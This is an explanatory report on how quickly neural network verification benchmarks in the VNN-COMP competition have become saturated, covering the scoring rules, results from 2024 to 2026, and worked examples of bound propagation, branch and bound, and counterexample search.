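# Benchmark saturation in neural network verification: how fast older benchmarks are solved, and how to renew them

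## What a verification benchmark contains and how verifiers are scored

Neural network verification studies how to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof or looks for an input on which the network misbehaves. Researchers compare verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of test problems. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has provided a common set of benchmarks every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results of the seventh edition, held in July 2026. Several verifiers now solve every problem in some of the older benchmarks. These benchmarks are called saturated, and they may no longer show which of those verifiers is better.

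### The verification question

Every verification problem combines a network *N*, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses φ for the input set and ψ for the set of acceptable outputs. The property holds if *N*(*x*) lies in ψ for every *x* in φ. If any *x* in φ gives an output outside ψ, the property is violated and that *x* is a counterexample. Competition files state the problem as a search for a counterexample, so the result tables show "sat" (satisfiable) when the property is violated and "unsat" when it holds.

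An image classifier, for example, computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the property is that the correct class keeps the highest score whenever each colour value moves up or down by at most ε. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses small colour images with 3,072 values each and sets ε to 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Even if only whole steps count, each value has up to three settings, so there are up to 3^3072 possible images. That is too many to test one by one, and as Brix and colleagues point out, a search that finds no counterexample does not show that the property holds.

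The standard controller example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the situation of the two aircraft and five outputs, one score per advisory. Brix and colleagues require that neither "strong left" nor "strong right" have the lowest score whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the controlled one. They read the lowest score as the worst option, whereas in Ladner and colleagues' description of the benchmark, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Under either reading, the check is whether any flight state in a given region produces a forbidden ordering of the scores.

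### Instances, benchmarks and suites

An instance is one test problem, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For the image classifier, an instance is one network, one starting image, one ε and a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 of them, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each. A suite is several benchmarks used together. The 2026 competition suite had 3,618 instances in all, with 24 benchmarks in its regular track and 6 in an extended track. Participants decided by vote which benchmarks went in each track.

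Benchmarks use two standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, so that every tool reads the same problem. On the VNN-COMP website, the competition's organisers also ask anyone who proposes a benchmark to generate its instances from a random seed. They can then draw new instances for the final run, which makes it harder for teams to tune their tools to particular instances.

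### How verifiers reach an answer

Most of the networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear part. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a verifier has computed a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* on *z* over the whole input set. If ℓ is at least 0, the neuron outputs *z*, and if *u* is at most 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a straight line. If ℓ is below 0 and *u* is above 0, the neuron is unstable, and no single straight line describes it.

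The verifier can then approximate the neuron's output. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual method, which encloses the output between an upper line from (ℓ, 0) to (*u*, *u*) and a lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With ℓ = −2 and *u* = 3, the upper line is at 1.2 when *z* is 0, although the true output is 0, and this kind of gap can carry over into the next layer. Alternatively, the verifier can split the problem into the case where *z* is negative and the case where it is positive. The neuron is stable in each case, so an exact linear function replaces the approximation, as *PREMAP* (2024) explains. Splitting *k* unstable neurons this way can produce up to 2^*k* cases.

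Three techniques recur in nearly all the leading tools:

- Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs by passing bounds on its inputs through it layer by layer.
- Branch and bound splits a problem that those bounds cannot settle into smaller cases and bounds each of them again.
- Counterexample search looks directly for a violating input, usually by following the network's gradients (projected gradient descent, or PGD).

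The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verifier as sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is violated. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every counterexample to be genuine. Bound propagation is sound because its bounds enclose every output the network can produce, so if the bounds satisfy the property, the network does too. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, does not meet this standard. It samples the input set, searches for extreme outputs and answers "holds" if the output range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes those answers as unsound. Soundness also applies only to the network as a mathematical object. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how differences between a full-precision model and its deployed version can lead sound verifiers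 to wrong conclusions.

A complete verifier settles every instance if it has enough time. An incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown" because, according to *FAME* (2026), its bounds are too loose to prove a true property. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline, is incomplete. It runs a PGD search, then bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither decides the instance. The distinction matters less in a competition because instances have time limits. A complete verifier that needs three hours for an instance with a two-minute limit scores zero, just as SuperSimple does when it returns "unknown".

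### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", lost 150 for each wrong one, and got 0 for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". One wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time. SobolBox fell just short of that rate on cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, where it got 19 of the 21 instances right and 2 wrong. Its total of 190 − 300 = −110 points was recorded as 0, as all negative totals were.

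The organisers then scaled each benchmark so that the best tool got 100:

score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points)

On ACAS Xu, the leaders earned the maximum of 1,860 points. NeuralSAT answered 183 instances correctly and none wrongly, for a score of 98.4. The tool nnenum also answered 183 correctly but got one wrong, and scored 90.3.

Scores are scaled relative to the best tool, so a score of 100 does not mean that a verifier solved every instance. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, scored 100 on the benchmark Challenging Certified Training by solving 38 of 60 instances. The solved share, the fraction of instances that a verifier answers correctly within the time limit, shows how close a benchmark is to being fully solved. Score and solved share can rank two tools in opposite orders. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances and got the last one wrong, while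 Vibecheck solved 53 and got none wrong, so Vibecheck scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83.

A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, and every benchmark has equal weight regardless of size. The smallest regular benchmark, cersyve, has 12 instances, and the largest, safeNLP, has 1,080. The best tools solved every instance in both, so each correct answer added about 8.3 points to a tool's total on cersyve but only about 0.09 on safeNLP.

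Verifiers earned no extra points for speed, as long as they answered within the time limit. On one ACAS Xu instance, PyRAT took 2.12 seconds and ACT took 99.3, and both received 10 points. In 2021, the fastest tool on an instance got two extra points and the runner-up got one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records that the 2025 edition, unlike earlier years, awarded no such bonus. The 2026 edition didn't award one either.

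Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits. Under the stated rule, these may total at most six hours per benchmark, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. ACAS Xu has 186 instances at 116 seconds each, which total 24 seconds less than the maximum. Two benchmarks in the 2026 statistics exceed it, linearizenn with a total of 15.0 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5 hours.

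Each team picked one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual CPUs and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two had a GPU but only 8 and 32 virtual CPUs. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the same GPU machine. The organisers also measured each tool's startup time on trivial networks and adjusted the time limits to account for it.

### When tools disagree

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. In 2021, when tools disagreed, the organisers accepted the majority answer, which could be wrong. Since 2022, a tool that answers "violated" has had to supply a concrete input that violates the property. If the input fails this check, the organisers treat the answer as wrong.

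Checking a counterexample means running the network on the submitted input and seeing whether the output breaks the requirement. Rounding complicates this, because two programs using finite precision can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier editions therefore accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the constraints changes the problem, since a property that holds for the original input set may fail for the slightly larger one. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct.

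In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of the standard software instead of using the values that tools reported. If the recomputed output violated the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had answered "holds" received the penalty. If the output violated the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its 10 points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the chosen software version.

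The scoring does not test "holds" answers directly. If a property is violated but no tool finds a counterexample, a tool that wrongly answers "holds" gets the same 10 points as it would for a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues say that such answers should eventually be required to come with proofs that others can check.

### Saturated, fully solved, too hard

A benchmark is saturated when its results no longer separate the verifiers one wants to compare. It is fully solved when at least one verifier has a solved share of 100%. A benchmark can meet either condition without the other. The table shows four imaginary benchmarks of ten instances each, with three verifiers that never give a wrong answer.

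| Benchmark | Tool A solves | Tool B solves | Tool C solves | Scores of A, B, C | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 7 | 4 | 100, 70, 40 | Fully solved, not saturated |
| X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100, 100, 100 | Fully solved and saturated |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 8 (the same eight) | 100, 100, 100 | Saturated, not fully solved |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | No tool has points | Too hard for every tool |

W is fully solved and still ranks the tools clearly. But A cannot score any higher on it, so W cannot show whether next year's version of A solves more. Brix and colleagues found a milder case in cifar2020, an image benchmark that the organisers carried over from the first competition as an unscored extra. So few unsolved instances remained that they judged it "a very insensitive measure" of further improvement.

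X and Y get identical scores, which is a good reason not to judge saturation from scores or solved shares alone. A fifth of Y is unsolved, but Y doesn't distinguish the three tools because they all solve the same eight instances. The CORA benchmark came close to this in 2026. The top seven tools solved between 145 and 152 of its 180 instances, and one of them was SuperSimple, which solved 147 without branching. If each tool had solved a different eight instances of Y, their totals would still tie, but the results on individual instances would distinguish them.

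Z does not separate the tools either, but calling it saturated would be misleading, because a better verifier or a longer time limit could produce differences. On X, the tools can no longer differ by solving more instances, so only running times or a wrong answer could still distinguish them.

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated also depends on which verifiers are compared. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, so the share of instances solved cannot be used to rank them. The newcomer n2v solved 118, so ACAS Xu is still a good test for verifiers at that level.

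## How quickly the older benchmarks were solved

The record starts with ACAS Xu. Its ten properties date from 2017, and the competition still uses the benchmark unchanged. For most other benchmarks, the networks, instances or time limits have changed from year to year, so comparisons across years are less precise.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons in six layers. The properties come from the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The Reluplex team later checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, as the competition still does.

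α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, the three tools that solved all 186 instances in 2026, rarely came anywhere near the 116-second limit. Ladner and colleagues list a running time for each tool on each instance. In a count covering 185 of the 186, Vibecheck finished 184 within ten seconds and PyRAT finished 182. For α,β-CROWN, a count covering 120 instances gives 119. The slowest runs in these counts took 12.9 seconds for α,β-CROWN, 18.1 for Vibecheck and 25.4 for PyRAT. On these instances, a limit of 30 seconds would have produced the same result.

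An instance that took a full day in 2017 therefore takes PyRAT at most 25.4 seconds now, which is at least 3,400 times faster. The two sets of runs used very different computers, so better algorithms account for only part of the speedup.

PyRAT needed less than two seconds on 170 of the 185 ACAS Xu instances, and its times for all 185 add up to about five minutes, compared with the six hours the competition allowed. These times exclude start-up, which took about 7.5 seconds per run. Over 185 runs, start-up would take about 23 minutes, far longer than the solving itself.

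A few instances are still harder than the rest. On instance 65, where the property holds, only five of the thirteen tools finished in time, and NeuralSAT and nnenum took 43 and 67 seconds. But there are too few such instances to distinguish the top tools. Even the baseline, SuperSimple, solved 92 of the 186 instances.

The 2026 edition also included two new benchmarks derived from ACAS Xu, each with 50 instances. They use version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which can express properties that involve more than one network. On isomorphic_acasxu, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Every property in monotonic_acasxu was violated, and four of the five tools with results found all 50 counterexamples. Of the two, only isomorphic_acasxu separates the three tools that tie on the original ACAS Xu.

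### The same twelve benchmarks in 2024 and 2026

The competition's suite grew from 20 benchmarks in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) to 25 in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues) and 30 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won the competition in all three years.

All twelve benchmarks in the 2024 regular track returned in the 2026 regular track: ACAS Xu, cGAN, cifar100, collins_rul_cnn, CORA, dist_shift, linearizenn, metaroom, nn4sys, safeNLP, tinyimagenet and tllverifybench. The table compares how many instances each tool solved across all twelve. The 2026 figures are sums of the per-benchmark results.

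| Tool | Solved in 2024 | Solved in 2026 | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,285 | 2,294 | GPU in both years |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2,283 | GPU |
| PyRAT | 1,760 | 2,118 | CPU only in 2024, GPU in 2026 |
| NeuralSAT | 489 (too low, see below) | 2,031 | GPU in both years |
| NNV | 736 | 1,712 | CPU only in 2024, GPU in 2026 |
| CORA | 828 (too low, see below) | 1,526 | GPU in both years |
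| nnenum | 1,398 | 1,257 | CPU only in both years |

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved only nine more instances in 2026 than in 2024, while the gap between first and second place shrank from 525 instances to 11. On these twelve benchmarks, most of the change since 2024 came from other tools catching up with α,β-CROWN, which was already close to the ceiling.

Vibecheck caught up fastest. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, and in its first competition it came within two instances of the 2024 winner's total.

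In 2026, α,β-CROWN missed 93 of the 2,387 instances in the twelve benchmarks. Of those 93, 91 were in three image-classification benchmarks: 40 in cifar100, 28 in CORA and 23 in tinyimagenet. It missed only 2 of the 1,807 instances in the other nine benchmarks, so a future version has almost no room to improve there.

The 2024 totals also limit how much the leader can have improved on the three hard benchmarks. If the twelve benchmarks had 2,387 instances in 2024 as well, α,β-CROWN missed 102 of them that year, so it missed at most 102 on the three hard benchmarks, compared with 91 in 2026. That is a gain of at most 11 out of 580 instances, or about two percentage points in two years. The assumption is plausible but not certain. ACAS Xu, cifar100, tinyimagenet and safeNLP, which make up 1,666 of the instances, had the same sizes in both years, but nn4sys had one more network in 2024.

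Two of the 2024 figures are poor measures of the tools' ability, because NeuralSAT and CORA lost credit that year for correct answers in the wrong output format. Brix and colleagues published corrected results in an appendix to their 2024 report. Before the correction, NeuralSAT had no successful counterexamples and a total score of 0, so its rise from 489 to 2,031 is partly due to the format problem. A total can also drop for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The tool nnenum solved fewer instances in 2026 than in 2024, and it got 54 wrong on safeNLP alone.

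### Which recurring benchmarks are fully solved

The next table shows the 2026 results for eight benchmarks that recur across editions. The year in a benchmark's name generally indicates its version, so cifar100_2024 is the 2024 version of cifar100. The best result is the largest number of instances that any single tool solved.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Average time limit | Best result in 2026 | Tools at 100% |
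|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu_2023 | Aircraft collision avoidance | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 3 |
| collins_rul_cnn_2022 | Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 348 s | 62 of 62 | 7 |
| tllverifybench_2023 | Synthetic networks with two inputs | about 600 s | 32 of 32 | 5 |
| nn4sys | Database lookups and video streaming | 111 s | 194 of 194 | 1 |
| ml4acopf_2024 | Predict power-grid settings | 600 s | 68 of 69 (98.6%) | 0 |
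| tinyimagenet_2024 | Sort images into 200 classes | 100 s | 178 of 200 (89.0%) | 0 |
| cifar100_2024 | Sort images into 100 classes | 100 s | 160 of 200 (80.0%) | 0 |
| vit_2023 | Classify images with small transformers | 100 s | 123 of 200 (61.5%), leaving out ACT | 0, leaving out ACT |

The four fully solved benchmarks differ a lot in how many tools reached 100%. Seven did so on collins_rul_cnn, including nnenum, which ran without a GPU. On nn4sys, only α,β-CROWN did, and its team had proposed the benchmark with researchers at Northeastern University. Vibecheck solved 184 of the 194 instances and PyRAT 163, so nn4sys can still be used to rank the leading tools. Five tools reached 100% on tllverifybench. One of them is SobolBox, whose "holds" answers aren't proofs, although the other four reached the same totals of 20 "holds" and 12 "violated".

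The vit row leaves out ACT's result, "holds" on all 200 instances, which the organisers credited, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample, but that is weak evidence that ACT is right, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed most instances with counterexamples. They warn that vit may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's lead is surprising because it did poorly on other image benchmarks, solving only 49 of 200 instances on cifar100 and 6 of 180 on CORA. It may have found a better method for transformers, but until someone checks its proofs, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

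Age doesn't predict very well whether a benchmark is fully solved. Of the fifteen regular benchmarks with a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, seven had at least one tool that solved every instance, again leaving out ACT's result on vit. Of the eight benchmarks with 2026 in their names, five had at least one such tool that same year. Two of those five, monotonic_acasxu and smart_turn_multimodal, contained only violated properties, so tools could solve them entirely by searching for counterexamples.

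Network size does not reliably predict difficulty either. VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the suite, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per instance. The two vit networks have at most 76,000 parameters, and the same tool solved fewer than two thirds of their instances.

### What happened to MNIST_FC, OVAL21 and CIFAR biasfield

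Three older image benchmarks, MNIST_FC, OVAL21 and CIFAR biasfield, were no longer scored by 2024. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University reused selected instances from these three and from ACAS Xu in relusplitter, a benchmark they proposed. They added versions with modified networks that compute the same function but are harder to verify. They shortened the time limits of the original instances based on earlier results, and gave the modified versions three times as long.

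α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in the 2026 version, including the old instances, which had shorter limits, and the harder copies. Li and Nguyen chose only some instances from each source, so this doesn't prove that either tool would solve the three old benchmarks in full. But it does make it unlikely that reusing them unchanged would separate the two leaders by much.

The harder copies still told other tools apart. NeuralSAT and ACT each solved 108 of the 120, PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple solved 52.

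### Where progress has been slower

On cifar100, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, left 40 of 200 instances unsolved within 100 seconds in 2026. The benchmark first appeared in 2022 with four networks, of which only the two medium-sized ones are still in use. Most of the 40 are probably true properties that the tool couldn't prove, since the proposers kept roughly 36 instances (about 18%) with known counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 33.

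The traffic-sign benchmark is unusual because the tools solved its instances only by finding counterexamples and proved no properties. Its three networks are binarised, which means that they restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and +1. With up to 480 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT 1. The 80% solved share for α,β-CROWN therefore measures only its ability to find counterexamples, not its ability to prove these networks safe. The properties in the nine open instances may hold, or they may have counterexamples that no tool found.

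The yolo benchmark, which uses a simplified object detector, is the reverse case. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved 64, and every answer was a proof. Two benchmarks with similar shares of solved instances can therefore measure quite different abilities.

Some CORA instances may be unsolved only because of the time limit. The benchmark's proposers wanted to reward fast verification, so they set a short limit, which works out to 30 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152 of the 180 instances. With ten minutes per instance, as on ml4acopf, they might solve more, and the benchmark would then look closer to being fully solved even though the tools had not improved.

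### Why different years are hard to compare

The networks in a benchmark can change while its name stays the same, as happened with cifar100. In nn4sys, the number of networks that choose video quality fell from six in 2024 to five in 2026. The Lyapunov benchmark, which tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable, changed more. The 2024 version, LSNC, had 40 instances whose networks contained sine and cosine functions. Its 2026 successor, LSNC-ReLU, has 80 instances and removes those functions by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, but that doesn't show that they would solve the 2024 version.

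Time limits can change which instances a benchmark contains. For tllverifybench, a fixed procedure chooses from 240 generated networks, 30 in each of eight sizes, and picks as many as fit into six hours. With a limit of about ten minutes per network, the 2026 benchmark included 32. A shorter limit would bring in more networks but leave less time for each, so the share solved could rise or fall even if the tools stayed the same.

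The organisers offered the same three Amazon machines in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but some teams switched between them. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2024 and 2025 and moved to one with a GPU in 2026. NNV made the same move in 2025. Part of their improvement in the table above may therefore come from the new machine.

Random draws add noise. The proposers of cifar100, tinyimagenet and safeNLP pick instances at random, and a new draw can be easier or harder than the last. If a tool solves a share *p* of the instances that could be drawn, its result on *n* of them has a standard error of

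√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, roughly the values for cifar100, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent draws has a standard error of about 4 points, so a tool would have to gain about 8 points, or 16 instances, before one could rule out luck with the usual 95% confidence. The nine extra instances that α,β-CROWN solved across all twelve shared benchmarks are too few to count as evidence of progress.

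The totals also suggest that the instances differed. On the twelve shared benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 993 counterexamples in 2024 and 963 in 2026, while its proofs rose from 1,292 to 1,331. A different mix of instances seems a more likely explanation than the tool becoming worse at finding counterexamples. The stricter checking of counterexamples in 2026 could also have contributed to the drop.

Tools can disagree even on a benchmark with a solved share of 100%. On adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear, a new benchmark with 50 instances, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but credited Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to 51, the organisers must have accepted opposite answers on at least one instance. The likely cause is the tolerance rule for borderline counterexamples.

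ACAS Xu avoids most of these problems. Its networks and properties are fixed, its instances are not drawn at random, and the time limit was 116 seconds in both 2024 and 2026. But because the instances are fixed, every team has had years to tune its tool to the same 186 problems, so a perfect result may partly reflect that tuning. Ladner and colleagues propose scored benchmarks designed specifically to track progress from year to year, and also want to reduce how much teams tune their tools.

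## Why the same problems now take seconds

Verifiers compute tighter bounds than they did in 2017, and they can bound thousands of cases at once. A function small enough to work through by hand shows what each improvement adds:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* + 0.5) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1

Neuron A computes ReLU(*x* + 0.5), neuron B computes ReLU(*x*), and *f* is A's output minus B's. The task is to prove that *f*(*x*) never falls below −0.1. In fact it never falls below 0, because *f* is 0 up to *x* = −0.5, climbs to 0.5 at *x* = 0 and stays there. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to work with bounds.

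### From intervals to optimised slopes

The simplest kind of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. A's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. B's output lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the difference is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, which is far too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons receive the same *x*. A outputs 0 only when *x* is at most −0.5, and B outputs 1 only when *x* is 1, so the difference can't be −1.

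Linear bounds keep *x* in the formula. CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines. For A it needs a lower line, and with slope 1 that line is *x* + 0.5. For B it needs the upper line, which runs from 0 at *x* = −1 to 1 at *x* = 1 and so equals 0.5*x* + 0.5. Subtracting gives

*f*(*x*) ≥ (*x* + 0.5) − (0.5*x* + 0.5) = 0.5*x*

The right-hand side is lowest at *x* = −1, where it is −0.5. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this substitution from the output back to the input, one layer at a time.

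A's lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, which makes the bound (α − 0.5)*x* + 0.5α − 0.5. Its minimum is −0.5 at slope 1 and −1 at slope 0. At α = 0.5 the *x* terms cancel and the bound is −0.25 everywhere, the best that any slope can achieve. α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. *Fast and Complete* (2020) combined this technique with branch and bound on parallel hardware. The search can stop at any time, because every allowed slope gives a valid bound.

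Older verifiers often passed these lines to a linear programming (LP) solver, a general-purpose program for optimising under linear constraints. An LP solver also gets −0.25 here. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that, with the best parameters, its form of bound propagation matches the LP result if the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed. When it also improves those hidden bounds, it can do better than the LP. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the α,β-CROWN team gave this as its reason for not using an LP solver to tighten bounds.

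### Splitting into cases

The bound of −0.25 is still below −0.1, so the verifier has to split, most naturally at *x* = 0, where B switches on. For *x* below 0, B outputs 0, so *f* equals A's output, which is never negative. For *x* at or above 0, both neurons are active and *f* = (*x* + 0.5) − *x* = 0.5. The lower of the two bounds is 0, which is above −0.1, so the property is proved.

This split is easy because B's input is *x* itself, so "B is active" means that *x* lies in the upper half of its range. In a deep network, a neuron's input depends on *x* in a complicated way, so the inputs that make the neuron active form an irregular part of the input set. Earlier bound-propagation methods replaced the split neuron with its exact linear form but ignored the condition when they computed the minimum. An LP solver could include the condition, but it needed much more computation.

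Splitting on A instead of B shows what this costs. In the case where A is active, *x* + 0.5 is at least 0, and the linear bound is again 0.5*x*. Over the whole range from −1 to 1 its minimum is −0.5, at *x* = −1, even though *x* = −1 doesn't belong to this case. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the condition:

*f*(*x*) ≥ 0.5*x* − β(*x* + 0.5), with β ≥ 0

When *x* ≥ −0.5, the subtracted term is never negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the bound is −0.25 everywhere, an improvement of 0.25 without an LP solver. The verifier can then use the condition to narrow B's input range to between −0.5 and 1. B's upper line becomes (2/3)(*x* + 0.5), which gives *f*(*x*) ≥ (1/3)(*x* + 0.5). With β = 1/3, the bound is then 0. In the other case, *x* is below −0.5, so both neurons output 0 and *f*(*x*) = 0.

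The β terms also let a verifier detect cases that cannot occur. If it splits both neurons, one of the four cases has A inactive and B active, which would require *x* to be both below −0.5 and at least 0. Each condition has a multiplier, and raising both together in this case raises the bound without limit. With multipliers of 10 for A and 9 for B, the bound is 5, and with 100 and 99 it is 50. This unlimited growth means the case is empty, so the verifier can drop it. Earlier methods without these terms could keep splitting empty cases or needed an LP solver to detect them.

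Both splits prove the property, but splitting on B needs less work. Verifiers therefore use rules to choose which neuron to split next. BaBSR estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for each and picks the one that raises the bound most.

### Cutting planes

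The relaxation in the worked example is weakest at *x* = −0.5, where it allows A to output 0 and B to output 0.25, although the real B outputs 0. Since *x* + 0.5 is always larger than *x*, A's output is never smaller than B's. Adding the inequality "A's output ≥ B's output" excludes the impossible point and raises the bound from −0.25 to 0 without a split.

Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. It holds for every real input but removes part of the relaxation. The example makes the method look more effective than it usually is, because this cut is practically the property itself. On a real network, a verifier has to find useful cuts automatically, and each one usually removes only a little of the relaxation.

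α,β-CROWN had cuts by the time of *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), through a method called GCP-CROWN that builds general cutting planes into bound propagation. A newer method, BICCOS, appears in the team's description for *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). BICCOS scores the influence of the neurons along each path of splits and uses the scores to strengthen its cuts. Its developers say in their abstract, which the website Wizwand reproduces, that it can produce hundreds of useful cuts during branch and bound, including on networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

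### Why few inputs or few unstable neurons make an instance easy

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for many cases together. LP solvers are hard to run this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of splitting on neurons. If it has to cut each range into 16 pieces to get tight enough bounds, the five inputs of ACAS Xu give 16⁵ = 1,048,576 boxes, or 53 batches of 20,000. In practice it needs fewer, since it splits only the boxes it hasn't settled. This method is impractical for an image with 3,072 inputs, because even halving every range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

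α,β-CROWN completely solved tllverifybench, ACAS Xu and LSNC-ReLU, whose networks have only two, five and six inputs, respectively. It did not fully solve cifar100 or tinyimagenet, whose networks have 3,072 and 9,408 inputs.

For images, verifiers split on neurons, and the number of possible cases depends on how many neurons are unstable. Ten unstable neurons allow at most 1,024 cases, while 300 would allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A smaller input set reduces the number of unstable neurons because it narrows the range of every neuron's input. In the worked example, both neurons are unstable when the input ranges from −1 to 1. Neither is unstable when it ranges from 0 to 1, so the linear bounds are exact there.

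This probably explains why metaroom is easy despite its 5,376 inputs. Its properties concern tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN missed at most two of its 100 instances. How a network was trained also matters. Six of the nine networks in the CORA benchmark were trained with methods meant to make verification easier, which may partly explain why SuperSimple did so well on it without splitting. The relusplitter benchmark, in contrast, makes stable neurons unstable.

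### Finding counterexamples quickly

If the property is false, a verifier that only computes bounds may split until time runs out. The leading tools therefore also search for a counterexample. Projected gradient descent starts from a point in the input set, moves in the direction that lowers *f*, and moves the point back into the set if it leaves.

Suppose the requirement were *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.1, which is false. The slope at *x* = −0.25 is 1, so a search that starts there and moves 0.5 downhill reaches a counterexample in one step, at *x* = −0.75, where *f* is 0. The slope at *x* = 0.5 is zero, so a search that starts there never moves. Tools therefore restart the search from many points, and a GPU can run the restarts in parallel.

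Simple searches already find most of the known counterexamples. In the 2026 regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182. It completed 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The more advanced methods therefore help mostly with proofs.

### How much better algorithms explain

Wang and colleagues compared their method with earlier verifiers on networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour pictures in ten classes. The table gives their results for the network they call Base on 100 properties, with a one-hour limit for each. A branch is one of the cases that splitting produces.

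| Verifier | How it computes bounds | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | LP solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| BDD+ with BaBSR | Lagrangian decomposition on a GPU | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| Fast and Complete | Linear bounds on a GPU, no split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| A.set with BaBSR | Tighter relaxation on a GPU | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | Linear bounds with split conditions on a GPU | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
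| β-CROWN with FSB | The same | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

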